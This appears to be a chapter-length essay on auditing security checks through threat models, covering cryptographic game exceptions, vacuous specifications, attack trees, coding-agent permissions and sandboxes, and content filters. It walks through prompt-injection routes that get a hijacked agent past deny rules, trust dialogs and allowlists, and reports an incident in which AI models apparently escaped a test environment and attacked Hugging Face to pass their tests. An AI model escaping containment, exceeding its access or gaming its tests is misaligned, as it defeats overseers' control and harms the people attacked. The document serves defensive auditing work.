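Bellare and colleagues raise the objection that the rule seems artificial, because an adversary who can have other messages decrypted should also be able to decrypt the one he cares about. They reply that an adversary can effectively end up able to decrypt other messages but not that one when two parties use encryption to agree on a key for a conversation. *Subtleties in the Definition of IND-CCA* (Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz, 2009) identifies several ways to word the exception and shows that, for public-key encryption, they do not all give the same notion of security.

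Protocols for agreeing on a key need a more elaborate exception, called a freshness condition. Here the adversary picks one conversation and tries to tell its secret key from a random string. He can learn the keys of other conversations, since a good protocol should keep one key safe even if others leak. Brzuska, Cremers and colleagues (2024), in *Falsifiability, Composability, and Comparability of Game-based Security Models for Key Exchange Protocols*, explain that his forbidden requests include the key he is trying to recognize and the key held at the other end of the same conversation, because a working protocol gives both ends the same key. Recognizing the second case takes the same kind of reasoning as working out what the adversary can learn by using his powers. Cryptographers have proposed several rules for deciding which two ends belong to the same conversation.

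Brzuska and colleagues describe three ways to deal with an adversary who wins trivially. A definition can exclude him from the start, let him play and then disregard his win, or withhold the answers that would reveal the key. One well-known model has to disregard wins afterward, because nobody can tell when the adversary picks his target whether he will later do something that makes the win trivial. A deployed system has the same difficulty when a later change, such as a new tool or shared folder, gives the adversary something he did not have under the original threat model.

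The exception holds only inside the game, where a tester enforces it. If a real system decrypts the challenge for an attacker, he learns its contents, regardless of any proof about the scheme. Whoever deploys the scheme therefore has to make sure that a real attacker cannot get the challenge decrypted, as the definition assumes.

### Specifications that pass for an empty reason

Engineers who verify hardware designs have long had to deal with meaningless passes. They use model checking, in which a program examines every state a design can reach to determine whether the design meets a written specification, such as "every request eventually gets an answer." A design in which no request can ever occur meets this specification, and engineers call such a pass vacuous.

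Beer and colleagues, at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, reported in 1997 that typically about 20% of the specifications for a new hardware design passed vacuously the first time engineers ran the verification. In their experience, each of these passes pointed to a real mistake in the design, the specification or the description of the design's surroundings. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites later studies in which the engineers did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. The 20% figure comes from hardware verification in the 1990s, so it is not an estimate of how many checks on AI systems are empty. It does show that skilled people who write exact specifications can regularly produce empty ones without noticing.

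Beer and colleagues later defined part of a specification as vacuous if engineers can replace it with any other statement without changing the result. For example, in "every request eventually gets an answer," they could replace "eventually gets an answer" with "makes 1 equal 2," which is impossible. If the design still passes, it never produces a request, so the original pass didn't depend on whether requests get answers.

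The shop's developer can check his own tests the same way. Suppose a test of the order service passes because no customer saw another customer's order. The developer replaces the owner comparison with one that approves everybody and runs the test again. If it still passes, none of the test customers asked for another customer's order, so the test is faulty, though the comparison may be correct.

A deletion test, which compares results with and without a check, can find no difference in two ways. If testers get the asset both times, the check did not protect it from them. If they fail both times, the result is much less informative, because another check may have stopped them or they may not have been good enough to reach this one. Before concluding anything from the failures, the auditor could remove the other checks too and confirm that the testers can then succeed.

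### Unknown routes, uncertain costs and other kinds of adversary

No attack tree is sure to be complete. Schneier recommends having other people add to the tree, one after another and possibly for months, but he accepts that people may still forget an attack. The graphs that Jha and colleagues generate contain every possible attack, but only within the model of the network that somebody wrote. AI can help with the search. *ThreatForest* (2026) presents a system of AI agents that draws up attack trees from a system's design. It also cites an evaluation in which leading language models' ability to find threats to real cloud infrastructure varied substantially with the prompting strategy, so a single automated run is weak evidence that no route is missing.

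Overlooking a route can make a check look better or worse than it is. In the original shop example, the routes took 5 and 8 hours, so moving the password added 3 hours to the attack. If the shop also had a forgotten web page from which anybody could copy all the addresses in an hour, the customer would use that, and moving the password would add no time. But if an unknown trick could get the password out of the prompt in 2 hours, moving the password would block that too. The fastest route would then go from 2 hours to 8, so moving the password would add 6 hours.

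The finding that a check protects nothing is more reliable than these figures. If the adversary already has the asset, an undiscovered route can't make it easier to get, so the check's value stays at zero even if the attack tree is incomplete. The auditor still has to be right about what the adversary can do, but that is much easier to establish than a complete list of attacks.

The effort an attack takes is uncertain even for known routes. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a book excerpt on attack trees, notes that its prices are for an attacker who hires other people to do the work. For a skilled attacker who works alone, hours might be a better unit. Schneier adds that the figures change as attacks become easier. An auditor can use ranges, and should put the most effort into estimating the route that the check does not affect. If talking the chatbot into looking up orders takes between 3 and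 20 hours, moving the password adds between 0 and 15 hours to the attacker's work. That range is the same whether the move raises the password route to 300 hours or 3,000.

Like the calculations by Copae and colleagues, the formula also assumes that the adversary takes the easiest route. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2023), in *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*, consider an attacker who wants to do the most damage within a budget. The budget alone can change how much a check matters. Moving the password, which lengthened the easiest route from 5 hours to 8, stops a customer who will work for only 6 hours but not one who will work for 10.

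The formula can give the wrong answer when some routes lead to more damage than others. Suppose that looking up orders takes 5 hours and yields one address, while getting the password takes 8 hours and yields the whole database. Blocking the password route leaves the fastest route at 5 hours, so the formula values the block at zero, although it prevents by far the larger loss. The auditor can correct this by treating one address and the whole database as separate assets and doing the calculation for each.

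Attackers also differ in what they are willing to do. Schneier notes that organized criminals may accept the risk of prison, while bored graduate students who study a system's security will seldom use bribery or blackmail. Evaluators can account for this by doing a separate calculation for each kind of attacker and leaving out the routes that attacker would never use. This works less well for people who act carelessly or on impulse, since they may not compare routes at all.

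## Auditing an agent's permissions, command rules and secrets

An attacker who hijacks a coding agent gains the agent's powers, so the agent's settings file also lists what the attacker can do. An auditor who reads the file this way can often find a useless check without running an attack.

### How the checks fit together

Slides on agent permissions from UT Austin distinguish what an agent can access from when it must ask for permission. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a separate setting for each. In Claude Code, permission rules help control both, and a sandbox sets further limits at a lower level.

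The simplest check is the permission prompt, which shows the user a command or file edit and waits for an answer. Rules settle some cases in advance. An allow rule lets an action run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the action. Claude Code applies deny rules first, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program around the model enforces these rules. A line in the project's instruction file telling the agent to leave a password alone only influences what the model tries to do.

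When the user first opens a folder in the agent, a trust dialog appears where he can say whether he trusts its contents. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. An operating-system sandbox limits the files and websites that a command, and every program it starts, can reach. The developer can also keep credentials where the agent can't read them.

| Layer | Main adversary | Where it acts |
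|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Agent that would otherwise make a mistake | Inside the model |
| Permission prompt | Overeager, mistaken or hijacked agent | Agent program, with the user deciding |
| Deny rule | Agent that takes the expected route | Agent program |
| Trust dialog | Author of a folder's files | Agent program, before it loads the folder's settings |
| Classifier | Overeager, mistaken or hijacked agent | A second model, before the action runs |
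| Sandbox | Hijacked agent and any program it starts | Operating system |
| Credentials kept elsewhere | Anyone who controls the agent | A separate service |

Most of these adversaries come from Anthropic's list of four reasons for dangerous actions. The trust dialog adds one more, the author of a folder's files. The table omits allow rules because they remove checks.

Command rules match the text of a command, so they can miss a differently written command that has the same effect. Anthropic therefore tells users that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" it names.

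### A file the agent may not read and a language it may run

Suppose the shop's developer uses Claude Code to maintain the order service. The project folder contains a file with the order database's password, and he adds a rule that blocks Claude Code from reading that file. Tired of approving every test run, he also allows any Python command. He has no sandbox, and he works in Manual mode, where Claude Code asks him about most risky actions that no rule allows or denies.

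The denial blocks Claude Code's own file tools and the common file-reading commands it recognizes. According to Anthropic, it does not apply to a Python program that opens files itself. Such a program runs under the developer's account and can read any file the developer can. In the threat model for a hijacked agent, an outsider can make the agent run any Python program on the developer's computer. The denial therefore does not stop him from getting the database password, which would let him copy customers' names and addresses.

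The password isn't in K, but the outsider can get it in one step by having a program read the file. Since nothing restricts the network, the same program can send him the contents. Removing the denial would give him nothing he can't already get, so the denial is empty. It would still be empty if the developer extended it to the names of all files that might hold a secret.

Suppose nobody has planted anything, and the developer asks why the tests can't connect to the database. The agent looks through the project's configuration, and without the denial it might well open the password file. The denial stops its reading tool from opening the file, which would otherwise send the password to the model's provider as part of the conversation. Freitag, a developer who tried a similar rule, got an error when he asked Claude Code to read such a file. The agent also left the file out when he asked for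 a list of the folder's contents.

An overeager agent may treat the error as an obstacle to finishing its task, even though it isn't after the password. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal. The denial is a weak check on such an agent, and may get weaker as models improve.

The developer could drop the Python rule instead. Claude Code would then ask him before running a Python command, so the outsider would need his approval. That is a real check, but perhaps a weak one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and that most of the 1,053 paid testers in an experiment approved a clearly dangerous command.

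### The same denial under a sandbox

The developer now turns on Claude Code's sandbox and changes nothing else. By default, commands inside it can write only in the project folder and can't reach the network, but they can read files, so a Python program could still open the password file. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* says the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

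Claude Code merges the paths in its permission rules into the sandbox's configuration. With the denial in place, the operating system therefore blocks access to the file for any command in the sandbox and any program that command starts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains why it matters where the rule is enforced. An agent program can inspect a command before it runs, but once the command starts another program, only the operating system can monitor and control what happens.

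The deletion test now gives a different result for the same line in the settings file, because a hijacked agent can read the password only if the developer removes the denial. NVIDIA adds that operating-system limits should make blocks on particular commands redundant, although such blocks may still help if the sandbox is misconfigured.

Before relying on this result, an auditor also needs to check Claude Code's permission rules, because the sandbox covers shell commands but not the file tools, which still depend on those rules. In the sandbox's own settings, a rule that allows reading a path overrides one that denies it, so a user can make a denied file readable again without removing the denial. The sandbox doesn't run on native Windows. NVIDIA points out that many agents run some things outside their sandboxes, such as hooks (commands that start automatically at set moments). Anthropic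 considers the shell sandbox insufficient on its own for fully unattended work and suggests running the agent inside a container or virtual machine.

Turning on the sandbox also removes a check, because sandboxed commands run without a prompt by default. Anthropic found that this cut prompts by 84%. The user then sees fewer commands, and more depends on the sandbox's configuration.

Network limits protect the password differently, because an outsider who can read it through the agent still has to get it out. How well they work depends on the list of approved sites. Anthropic warns people who run the agent in a container that the agent can send data to any site they allow. The company learned this from one of its own products.

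Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, has to reach Anthropic's servers, so those servers were on its approved list. An outside report showed that hidden instructions in a file could get the agent to upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox worked as designed, but the list checked only where the data was going, so it gave no protection against an attacker with an Anthropic account, which anyone can open. Anthropic now thinks of each approved site as "a capability grant" covering everything a person can do there, and it lets through only requests that carry the session's own credential.

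### Keeping the password somewhere else

The order service needs the password to run its tests, but the sandbox now hides it from the tests too. Making an exception for them would let a hijacked agent read the file again. The developer could instead keep the password off the machine. NVIDIA recommends starting a sandbox with few credentials or none, and adding only what the current task needs. Ideally, the agent never holds a long-lived secret, and a broker outside its reach issues short-lived tokens on request.

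When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, Anthropic says, the user's GitHub credential never enters the virtual machine where the agent works. The machine holds a short-lived credential that works only for that session, and a proxy outside the machine attaches the real one to each request. The proxy also rejects some requests, such as those to delete a branch. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes an earlier version of the proxy that could check that the agent was pushing changes only to the branch configured for the session. According to the current documentation, the repository owner's GitHub rules determine which branches the agent can push to.

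In the shop, a broker could hold the database password and pass on the agent's queries. There would then be no reason to block the agent from reading the password file. An outsider who hijacked the agent could still use the broker for as long as the session lasted. If the broker forwarded every query, the outsider could ask for all the customers' addresses without seeing the password. The auditor therefore has to write a new sentence: "The broker stops an outsider, who can make the agent send any query, from reading customers' names and addresses." The broker could do this by connecting the agent only to a test database of invented customers.

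| Setup | Can a hijacked agent read the password? | What the read denial adds against it |
|---|---|---|
| Any Python command allowed, no sandbox | Yes | Nothing |
| Sandbox without the denial | Yes, but it can send it only to approved sites | Not in place |
| Sandbox with the denial | No | Keeps the password from file tools and sandboxed programs |
| Password held by a broker | No, there is no password on the machine | Nothing |

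### How common such rules are, and why auto mode ignores them

Rules like the developer's Python rule are common. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow rule for shell commands. Five percent allowed any command outright, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. These figures all appear to be shares of the same group of users. If so, nearly everyone who had written a rule had let the agent run almost anything. The share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

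A quarter of interactive sessions also started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Deny rules still apply in that mode, but a rule denying access to a file protects the file no better than the developer's original rule did, unless something outside the agent restricts the agent.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. They don't include how many of the users had also denied access to a secrets file, or how many ran the agent in a sandbox or container, so they aren't a count of checks that protect nothing. Even so, they show that an auditor should look at the allow rules before the denials.

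When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules that allow any shell command, any use of an interpreter, or certain other actions that give equivalent power, but a rule for one specific test command stays in force. Claude Code checks permission rules before the classifier, so a rule allowing any use of Python would let a hijacked agent run everything through Python without the classifier seeing it. Anthropic concedes that any list of these broad rules will be incomplete. The settings file doesn't change, and the suspended rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

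This makes the developer's denial useful even without a sandbox. In auto mode, the agent can read project files without review, so without the denial the outsider could have it open the password file directly. With the denial, he has to get a Python command past the classifier, so the denial protects the file about as well as the classifier does. An auditor therefore has to record which mode the agent runs in, because the same rule can be useful in one mode and protect nothing in another.

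Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks built to find its failures. Anthropic reports that the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after it was strengthened. On the attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the stronger version caught about half of those the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. The attacks covered many kinds of failure, so 7% isn't the chance of stealing this particular password, but an outsider who can keep trying might well succeed.

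### Settings the agent can change

Suppose the developer's deny rule is in a settings file inside the project folder, where the agent edits files. If the agent can edit the settings too, the outsider can have it delete the rule or add one that allows whatever he wants. The deny rule would then protect nothing, even if the operating system had enforced it perfectly until then.

Anthropic says that in Claude Code's auto mode, a write to the settings folder goes to the classifier even if an allow rule would permit it, and the classifier is instructed to block changes to the agent's own permissions. This protection does not apply in the mode that bypasses permissions. Anthropic also prevents a project's files from turning on either mode for whoever opens the project.

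NVIDIA's security testers want a stricter rule where an agent can never change its own configuration, even with the user's approval, and the user makes any changes by hand. One of their concerns is that if somebody adds a harmful hook to a shared project, it can affect everyone who copies the project.

Neither protection would help in the developer's original setup, because a Python program can write wherever his account can, whatever Claude Code's rules are. The outsider can already run any program he likes, but only while the agent follows the planted text. Altered settings would remain after that and give him control over future sessions. Those sessions therefore need separate protection, either a sandbox that blocks writes to the settings file or settings that an administrator installs where the developer's account can't change them.

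### What a trust dialog gives away

A stranger's project can come with its own settings, including allow rules and commands to run at startup. The trust dialog is meant to keep the project's author from using them until the user agrees.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of ways to run code from a folder before the user had answered Claude Code's dialog asking whether to trust that folder. The dialog protected nothing in these cases, because the folder's author could already run code by the time it appeared. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it processes the project's configuration.

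The behavior after the user agrees is more contentious. *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report by the security company Adversa AI, described how Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI could all start programs defined by the project as soon as the user accepted the dialog. These programs, called MCP servers, give the agent extra tools, but they run with the user's full privileges and can reach files outside the folder.

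Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model. It considers the dialog the security boundary for everything in a project's configuration. In its view, a user who accepts the dialog has consented to that configuration, so nothing the configuration then does is a breach.

Adversa AI objects that users didn't know what they were agreeing to, though it doesn't dispute Anthropic's right to draw the boundary there. The dialog asked users whether they trusted the project but didn't mention that programs would start. An earlier version had warned them and offered to open the folder with the servers turned off. Gemini's dialog listed the servers by name, Cursor's warned about them without listing them, and Copilot's didn't mention them. The default answer was yes in all four dialogs, including Anthropic's.

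Anthropic's reasoning resembles Raymond Chen's about Windows administrators, who gain nothing from an attack that only does what they can already do. But an attacker on Windows has to become an administrator first, while a project's author gets his power from a user who may not realize they are granting it. It is reasonable to stop guarding the asset once the user accepts the dialog, if the dialog is a real check. Adversa AI was probably right that the dialog it tested was poor.

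Anthropic's documentation now describes a dialog that lists the allow rules and extra folders a project would grant, and project servers have their own approval prompt. These prompts address much of the critics' complaint when a user is at the keyboard. Unattended runs never show the dialog, however, and Anthropic advises users to decide beforehand what an unfamiliar project may run.

*Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by the security company Mindgard, argues that a user who trusts a folder in Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI also trusts every later change to it, including changes by people who hadn't yet joined the project. Mindgard reported this to three makers in February 2026, and all three closed the reports. A threat model for someone who joins later has to assume the user already trusts the folder, so the trust dialog offers no protection against that person.

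### Testing with the model already compromised

In February 2026, during an authorized exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's guardrails check for actions the user didn't ask for, but this request came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the agent.

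Current models resist planted instructions much better than earlier ones, which makes it difficult to test the checks around them. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each against agents that read hostile material. No attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode, but even when the testers bypassed permissions, only 0.09% succeeded on average. Comparing these results reveals little about how much protection auto mode adds, because the models so rarely followed the planted instructions that its classifier had almost nothing to catch.

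*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) puts the model in a process that can only propose actions. A separate process holds the tools and a validator, which checks each proposal against fixed rules and then, if necessary, against classifiers, a second language model and finally a human. In early runs, three models refused every harmful task whether or not the validator was on, so these runs did not test the validator. Fokou therefore left the model out and sent harmful tool calls straight to the validator, as a fully compromised agent might.

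All 280 harmful calls ran with the validator off. Turning it on blocked 277 of them (98.9%) and none of the 50 legitimate actions. A stricter configuration blocked all 280, but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions. This deletion test is much clearer than one in which a well-behaved model refuses every harmful call before it reaches the validator.

These figures probably overstate how well the system works. Testing revealed gaps in the rules, including unprotected secrets files, and Fokou fixed them and added 17 attack-detection patterns before obtaining the final results. The 98.9% therefore comes partly from cases that had helped shape the rules, and new attacks might succeed more often. The test found no false alarms, but it included only 50 legitimate actions, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%.

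Fokou argues that safety instructions in a prompt give "zero protection" once the model is compromised. This is true by assumption, because an adversary who controls the model already has everything the instructions were meant to keep from him. The instructions and the model's training may still stop an outsider who hasn't yet taken control. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.7 suggest that this protection is weak, since attacks on the model succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses.

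Fokou also acknowledges that the validator examines the command that starts a script but not the script itself, so it can miss harmful code that a compromised agent has written. Fokou proposes tracking which files the agent wrote and analyzing scripts before they run. Without such measures, if the shop's developer used Parallax and allowed Python commands, they would still need the operating system to stop Python scripts from reading the password.

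## Auditing content filters on text the user supplied and on models the user runs

A content filter examines the text going into or out of a model and blocks whatever looks dangerous, although the same text may be dangerous for one person to have and harmless for another. Filtering is therefore harder than protecting a password file, which an operating system can keep from every program on a computer just by identifying the file. An auditor can expose many useless filters by asking whether the person being blocked supplied the material and who controls the machine the filter runs on.

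Suppose the shop's developer adds a filter that blanks out phone numbers in the chatbot's replies. If a customer types his own number and asks the chatbot to read it back, the filter hides a number he already knows. If a fault in the order service sends the chatbot a stranger's number, the same filter protects the stranger's number. But if the filter runs in the shop's web page, the customer's browser receives the full reply before the filter is applied, and he can read the stranger's number there. The filtering rule is the same in all three cases, so an auditor needs to know where the number came from and where the filter runs to judge whether it protects anything.

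### What OpenAI lets a model do with the user's own text

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, forbids them to produce restricted content, such as dangerous instructions and sensitive personal data. The October 2025 version makes an exception for material that the user has put directly into the conversation. The model may translate, paraphrase, summarize, classify, encode or reformat such text, or improve its grammar. In one example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, and the model should produce it.

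OpenAI reasons that transforming content adds minimal risk if the user already has it, especially since many simpler tools can translate or spell-check a text. It also says the service has legitimate uses, such as content moderation. In threat-model terms, the attacker already has the text, so refusing to reformat it would protect nothing.

Under the exception, the model may use only what is in the user's text. It may not add dangerous details, fill in missing parts, or clarify or correct instructions meant to cause harm. The user has to supply the text itself, not just a link or a title. The exception covers information, not actions, so a model may translate an order to delete a database but may not carry it out. A good cause, such as research, doesn't widen the exception, and OpenAI's other policies still apply. Under one of them, the model must refuse to help a user who reveals an illicit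 purpose, even if it would have given somebody else the same information.

OpenAI is stricter about material that the user could find but hasn't supplied. It doesn't want a model to compile the home addresses and Social Security numbers of a company's employees, even if they have leaked online. The person asking may not have found the leaked data, and collecting it could take him days, so it differs from data he already has. Requiring the user to supply the text also means the model doesn't have to guess what he could find.

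The Model Spec has changed since then. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarize updates from December 2025 and August 2026 without mentioning the exception. On October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced a version organized around five values, including minimizing harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reviewed the changes and found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. That judgment is about the whole document, so an auditor who depends on a particular limit should take its wording from the current text.

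A product might not follow a written exception. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target that its models do not yet fully meet, and says that monitoring and policy enforcement are separate layers of its products. One of those layers could block a request that the model would have accepted, so the auditor has to test the product by pasting in text and checking how it responds.

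### What a translation or a repair can add

OpenAI's reasoning works well if the asset is the text itself, but less well if the asset is what the user can do with it.

Suppose a man has a manual for making a poison, written in a language he can't read. A translation would let him follow it, and OpenAI would say he could get one from another program. If a free website translates the language well, a model's refusal delays him by about a minute and protects almost nothing. But if the manual is a blurred scan of handwritten notes in a language that ordinary programs handle badly, a capable model may be the only translator he can use without showing the manual to another person. Refusing him would then provide some protection. The argument that he could use other tools is therefore weakest for difficult texts, which are also the ones he would most want a capable model to translate.

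Repairing a manual adds more than correcting its grammar. If the manual leaves out an amount, the man has a text but not a working method, and a correction would supply what was missing. OpenAI forbids this, but grammar and repair can be hard to separate. A garbled sentence might mean that the reader should heat a mixture before adding something to it, or afterward. Anybody who makes the sentence clear has to choose an order, and the right choice repairs the instruction. A model that obeys both rules would have to improve the grammar but leave the order of the steps unclear. Translators face the same difficulty, because an ambiguous phrase in one language may have no equally ambiguous counterpart in another.

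A transformation can also save time. A thief with 50,000 stolen emails doesn't know which ones he could use for blackmail, and reading them at ten seconds each would take him about 139 hours. Sorting them by subject is classification, which the exception appears to allow if he doesn't reveal his purpose. OpenAI tells the model to assume that users have the right to supply their material, and relies partly on monitoring and other measures outside the model to deal with misuse. A practical reason for this is that the model often has too little information to tell a thief from a lawyer preparing for a trial.

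| Request | What the user already has | What the answer could add | October 2025 exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a list of names into a spreadsheet | The names | A few minutes, or hours for a long list | Allows it |
| Translate a dangerous manual | Text he can't read | Instructions he can follow, if no other tool can translate them | Allows it |
| Sort stolen emails by subject | All the emails | Many hours of reading | Appears to allow it if he hides his purpose |
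| Supply an amount missing from the manual | Instructions that don't work | Instructions that work | Forbids it |

An auditor should therefore record what the user lacks as well as what he has. A filter that stops a man from getting a manual he already has protects nothing. If he can't read the manual, though, a filter that stops him from getting a version he can follow may be useful. To find out, the auditor can try the manual in the other tools the man could use.

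### The log that hosted models would not analyze

A company that investigates an attack has to work with dangerous text that somebody else wrote. In July 2026 this caused trouble for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on a machine that processes datasets, then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. A swarm of AI agents carried out the whole campaign in tens of thousands of automated actions. They reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models or datasets.

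Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to pick out real warnings from daily noise, had flagged the intrusion. The company then wanted AI agents to analyze the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models that run on their providers' servers. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Using AI agents, it finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

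At the time, Hugging Face didn't know which model had powered the attack. Five days later, OpenAI announced that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were responsible (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). They had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face to get information that would help them pass their tests.

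Hugging Face supplied the blocked material from its own records. If the guardrails were meant to keep attack commands from Hugging Face, they protected nothing, and the attacker, who wrote the commands, already had them too. But the providers could reply that the guardrails were there to withhold analysis. A beginner who has copied malicious code from a forum may not understand it, and a model that explains the code could help him use it. Hugging Face was asking for much the same kind of help. On that reading, the guardrails did protect something, but they also stopped a defender who urgently needed the analysis.

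The company wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and passed its feedback on to the providers. That restraint seems right. The incident shows how the guardrails hindered one defender but gives almost no evidence about how many attackers they stop, because the attackers here were models that had broken out of their own developer's tests, not customers asking a hosted model for help.

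David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, drew a stronger conclusion. He saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). If GLM-5.2 gives an attacker the same help for the same effort, blocking the attacker on a hosted model gains nothing. Establishing this would require comparing the models on the tasks attackers care about, and Hugging Face's log analysis is only one task, performed by experts with their own hardware.

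Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that a defender in the middle of an incident needs tools that will examine malicious code and won't get the defender's account flagged. His company's business depends on open models, and he had opposed restrictions on them before the attack. His point about timing is still good, because a delay of hours matters much more while an intruder is inside the network than during a routine review.

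### Checking who is asking

Hugging Face blamed the guardrails' inability to distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. A more accurate filter might help with careless attackers, but the text gives it limited evidence, because the same command can appear in an attacker's notes and in his victim's log. If the filter accepts anything that looks like a log, or any user who says he is investigating a break-in, an attacker can format his commands as a log or make the same claim. The shop's order service had the same problem when a customer claimed to own somebody else's order, and the developer solved it by checking which account was logged in.

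OpenAI has adopted a check of this kind for security work. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, its Daybreak program has offered approved defenders two access tiers, Blue and Red, for explicitly authorized work since August 7, 2026. OpenAI recommends starting with Blue, which gives access to general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, for most defensive tasks. In November it added GPT-6 Cyber, which approved users can direct to investigate vulnerabilities, reproduce them in a test environment and verify the fixes.

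The threat model for such a program would read: "Approval stops an attacker, who can write anything in a prompt, from getting a model's help with malicious code, which could speed up a break-in." The attacker can't pass this check by rewording his request. He would need to deceive the people who grant approval or take over an approved account, so the check offers some protection, though it may be weak.

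Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and vet a capable model that they can run themselves before an incident. A company that prefers a hosted model would need to apply for approval just as early, and would still have to send the provider its logs, including any passwords the attacker had collected.

### A filter on a machine the adversary controls

Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so no one else's filter checked its requests or the model's replies. An attacker can do the same. Whoever runs a model decides which programs check requests and replies, so a filter that comes with a downloaded model runs only if the user starts it. The user can also retrain the model to remove the refusals its developer trained into it. The license may forbid retraining, which could deter a business that fears a lawsuit, but it won't stop someone who is already planning a crime.

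Trained refusals protect less against unskilled downloaders once someone more skilled publishes an altered copy of the model, because the others can then download that copy instead. The developer can't recall the altered copies or the originals. The auditor should therefore add any altered copies already in circulation to the list of what even an unskilled adversary has.

A filter on an open-weight model can still protect something. If the shop runs such a model behind a filter on its own server, the customer can't alter either of them, so the filter can stop the customer. It couldn't stop the shop's developer, who could switch it off. Refusals also help people who don't modify the model. A family that installs a chatbot on a home computer may be glad that it won't explain to a child how to mix dangerous chemicals, even though an expert could remove that refusal.

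A developer can't count those refusals as protection against a skilled adversary who has the files. To find out how dangerous a release would be, the developer has to test what the model can do for someone who has overcome the refusals.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss in an attacker's hands

OpenAI did this before it released two open-weight models in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concedes that malicious parties could increase the models' harmful capabilities, and concludes that a proper assessment has to include the changes they could feasibly make.

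In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as the attacker and trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they used tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the results with those of other open and closed models.

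The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the High level in the company's framework for dangerous capabilities. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI reports that on most of the biology evaluations, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. These findings contributed to the decision to release the models.

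The study assumes an attacker has what a real one would have, and its result could have been different. If the altered model had reached the High level, OpenAI would have had evidence against releasing it. A test that only counted how often the original model refused dangerous requests could not have produced that evidence, since a skilled attacker would not use the original.

OpenAI's comparison with the High level measures how dangerous the altered model is in itself, while its comparison with other open models measures the model's uplift over what an attacker could already download. A small uplift is a good reason to think that one release does little harm. But if every developer releases a model slightly better than the last one and measures only that step, the steps can add up to a large increase that doesn't show up in any single assessment. Developers should therefore keep the comparison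 with a fixed level even when the uplift is small, because it can reveal the accumulated increase.

A worst-case study can also underestimate the worst case, because attackers can return to the same files years later with better training methods, better tools and data from stronger models. OpenAI used its own training technology, which it considers the best in the field and which most attackers in 2025 could not have matched. The result is therefore a more reliable guide to the months after a release than to the following decade.

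The result also covers only one family of models. OpenAI has since retired o3, the model it used for comparison, from ChatGPT. In July 2026 Forlini cited a report that GLM-5.2 was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, two much newer closed models. Anyone releasing an open model that strong needs a new study and can't rely on the gpt-oss result.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

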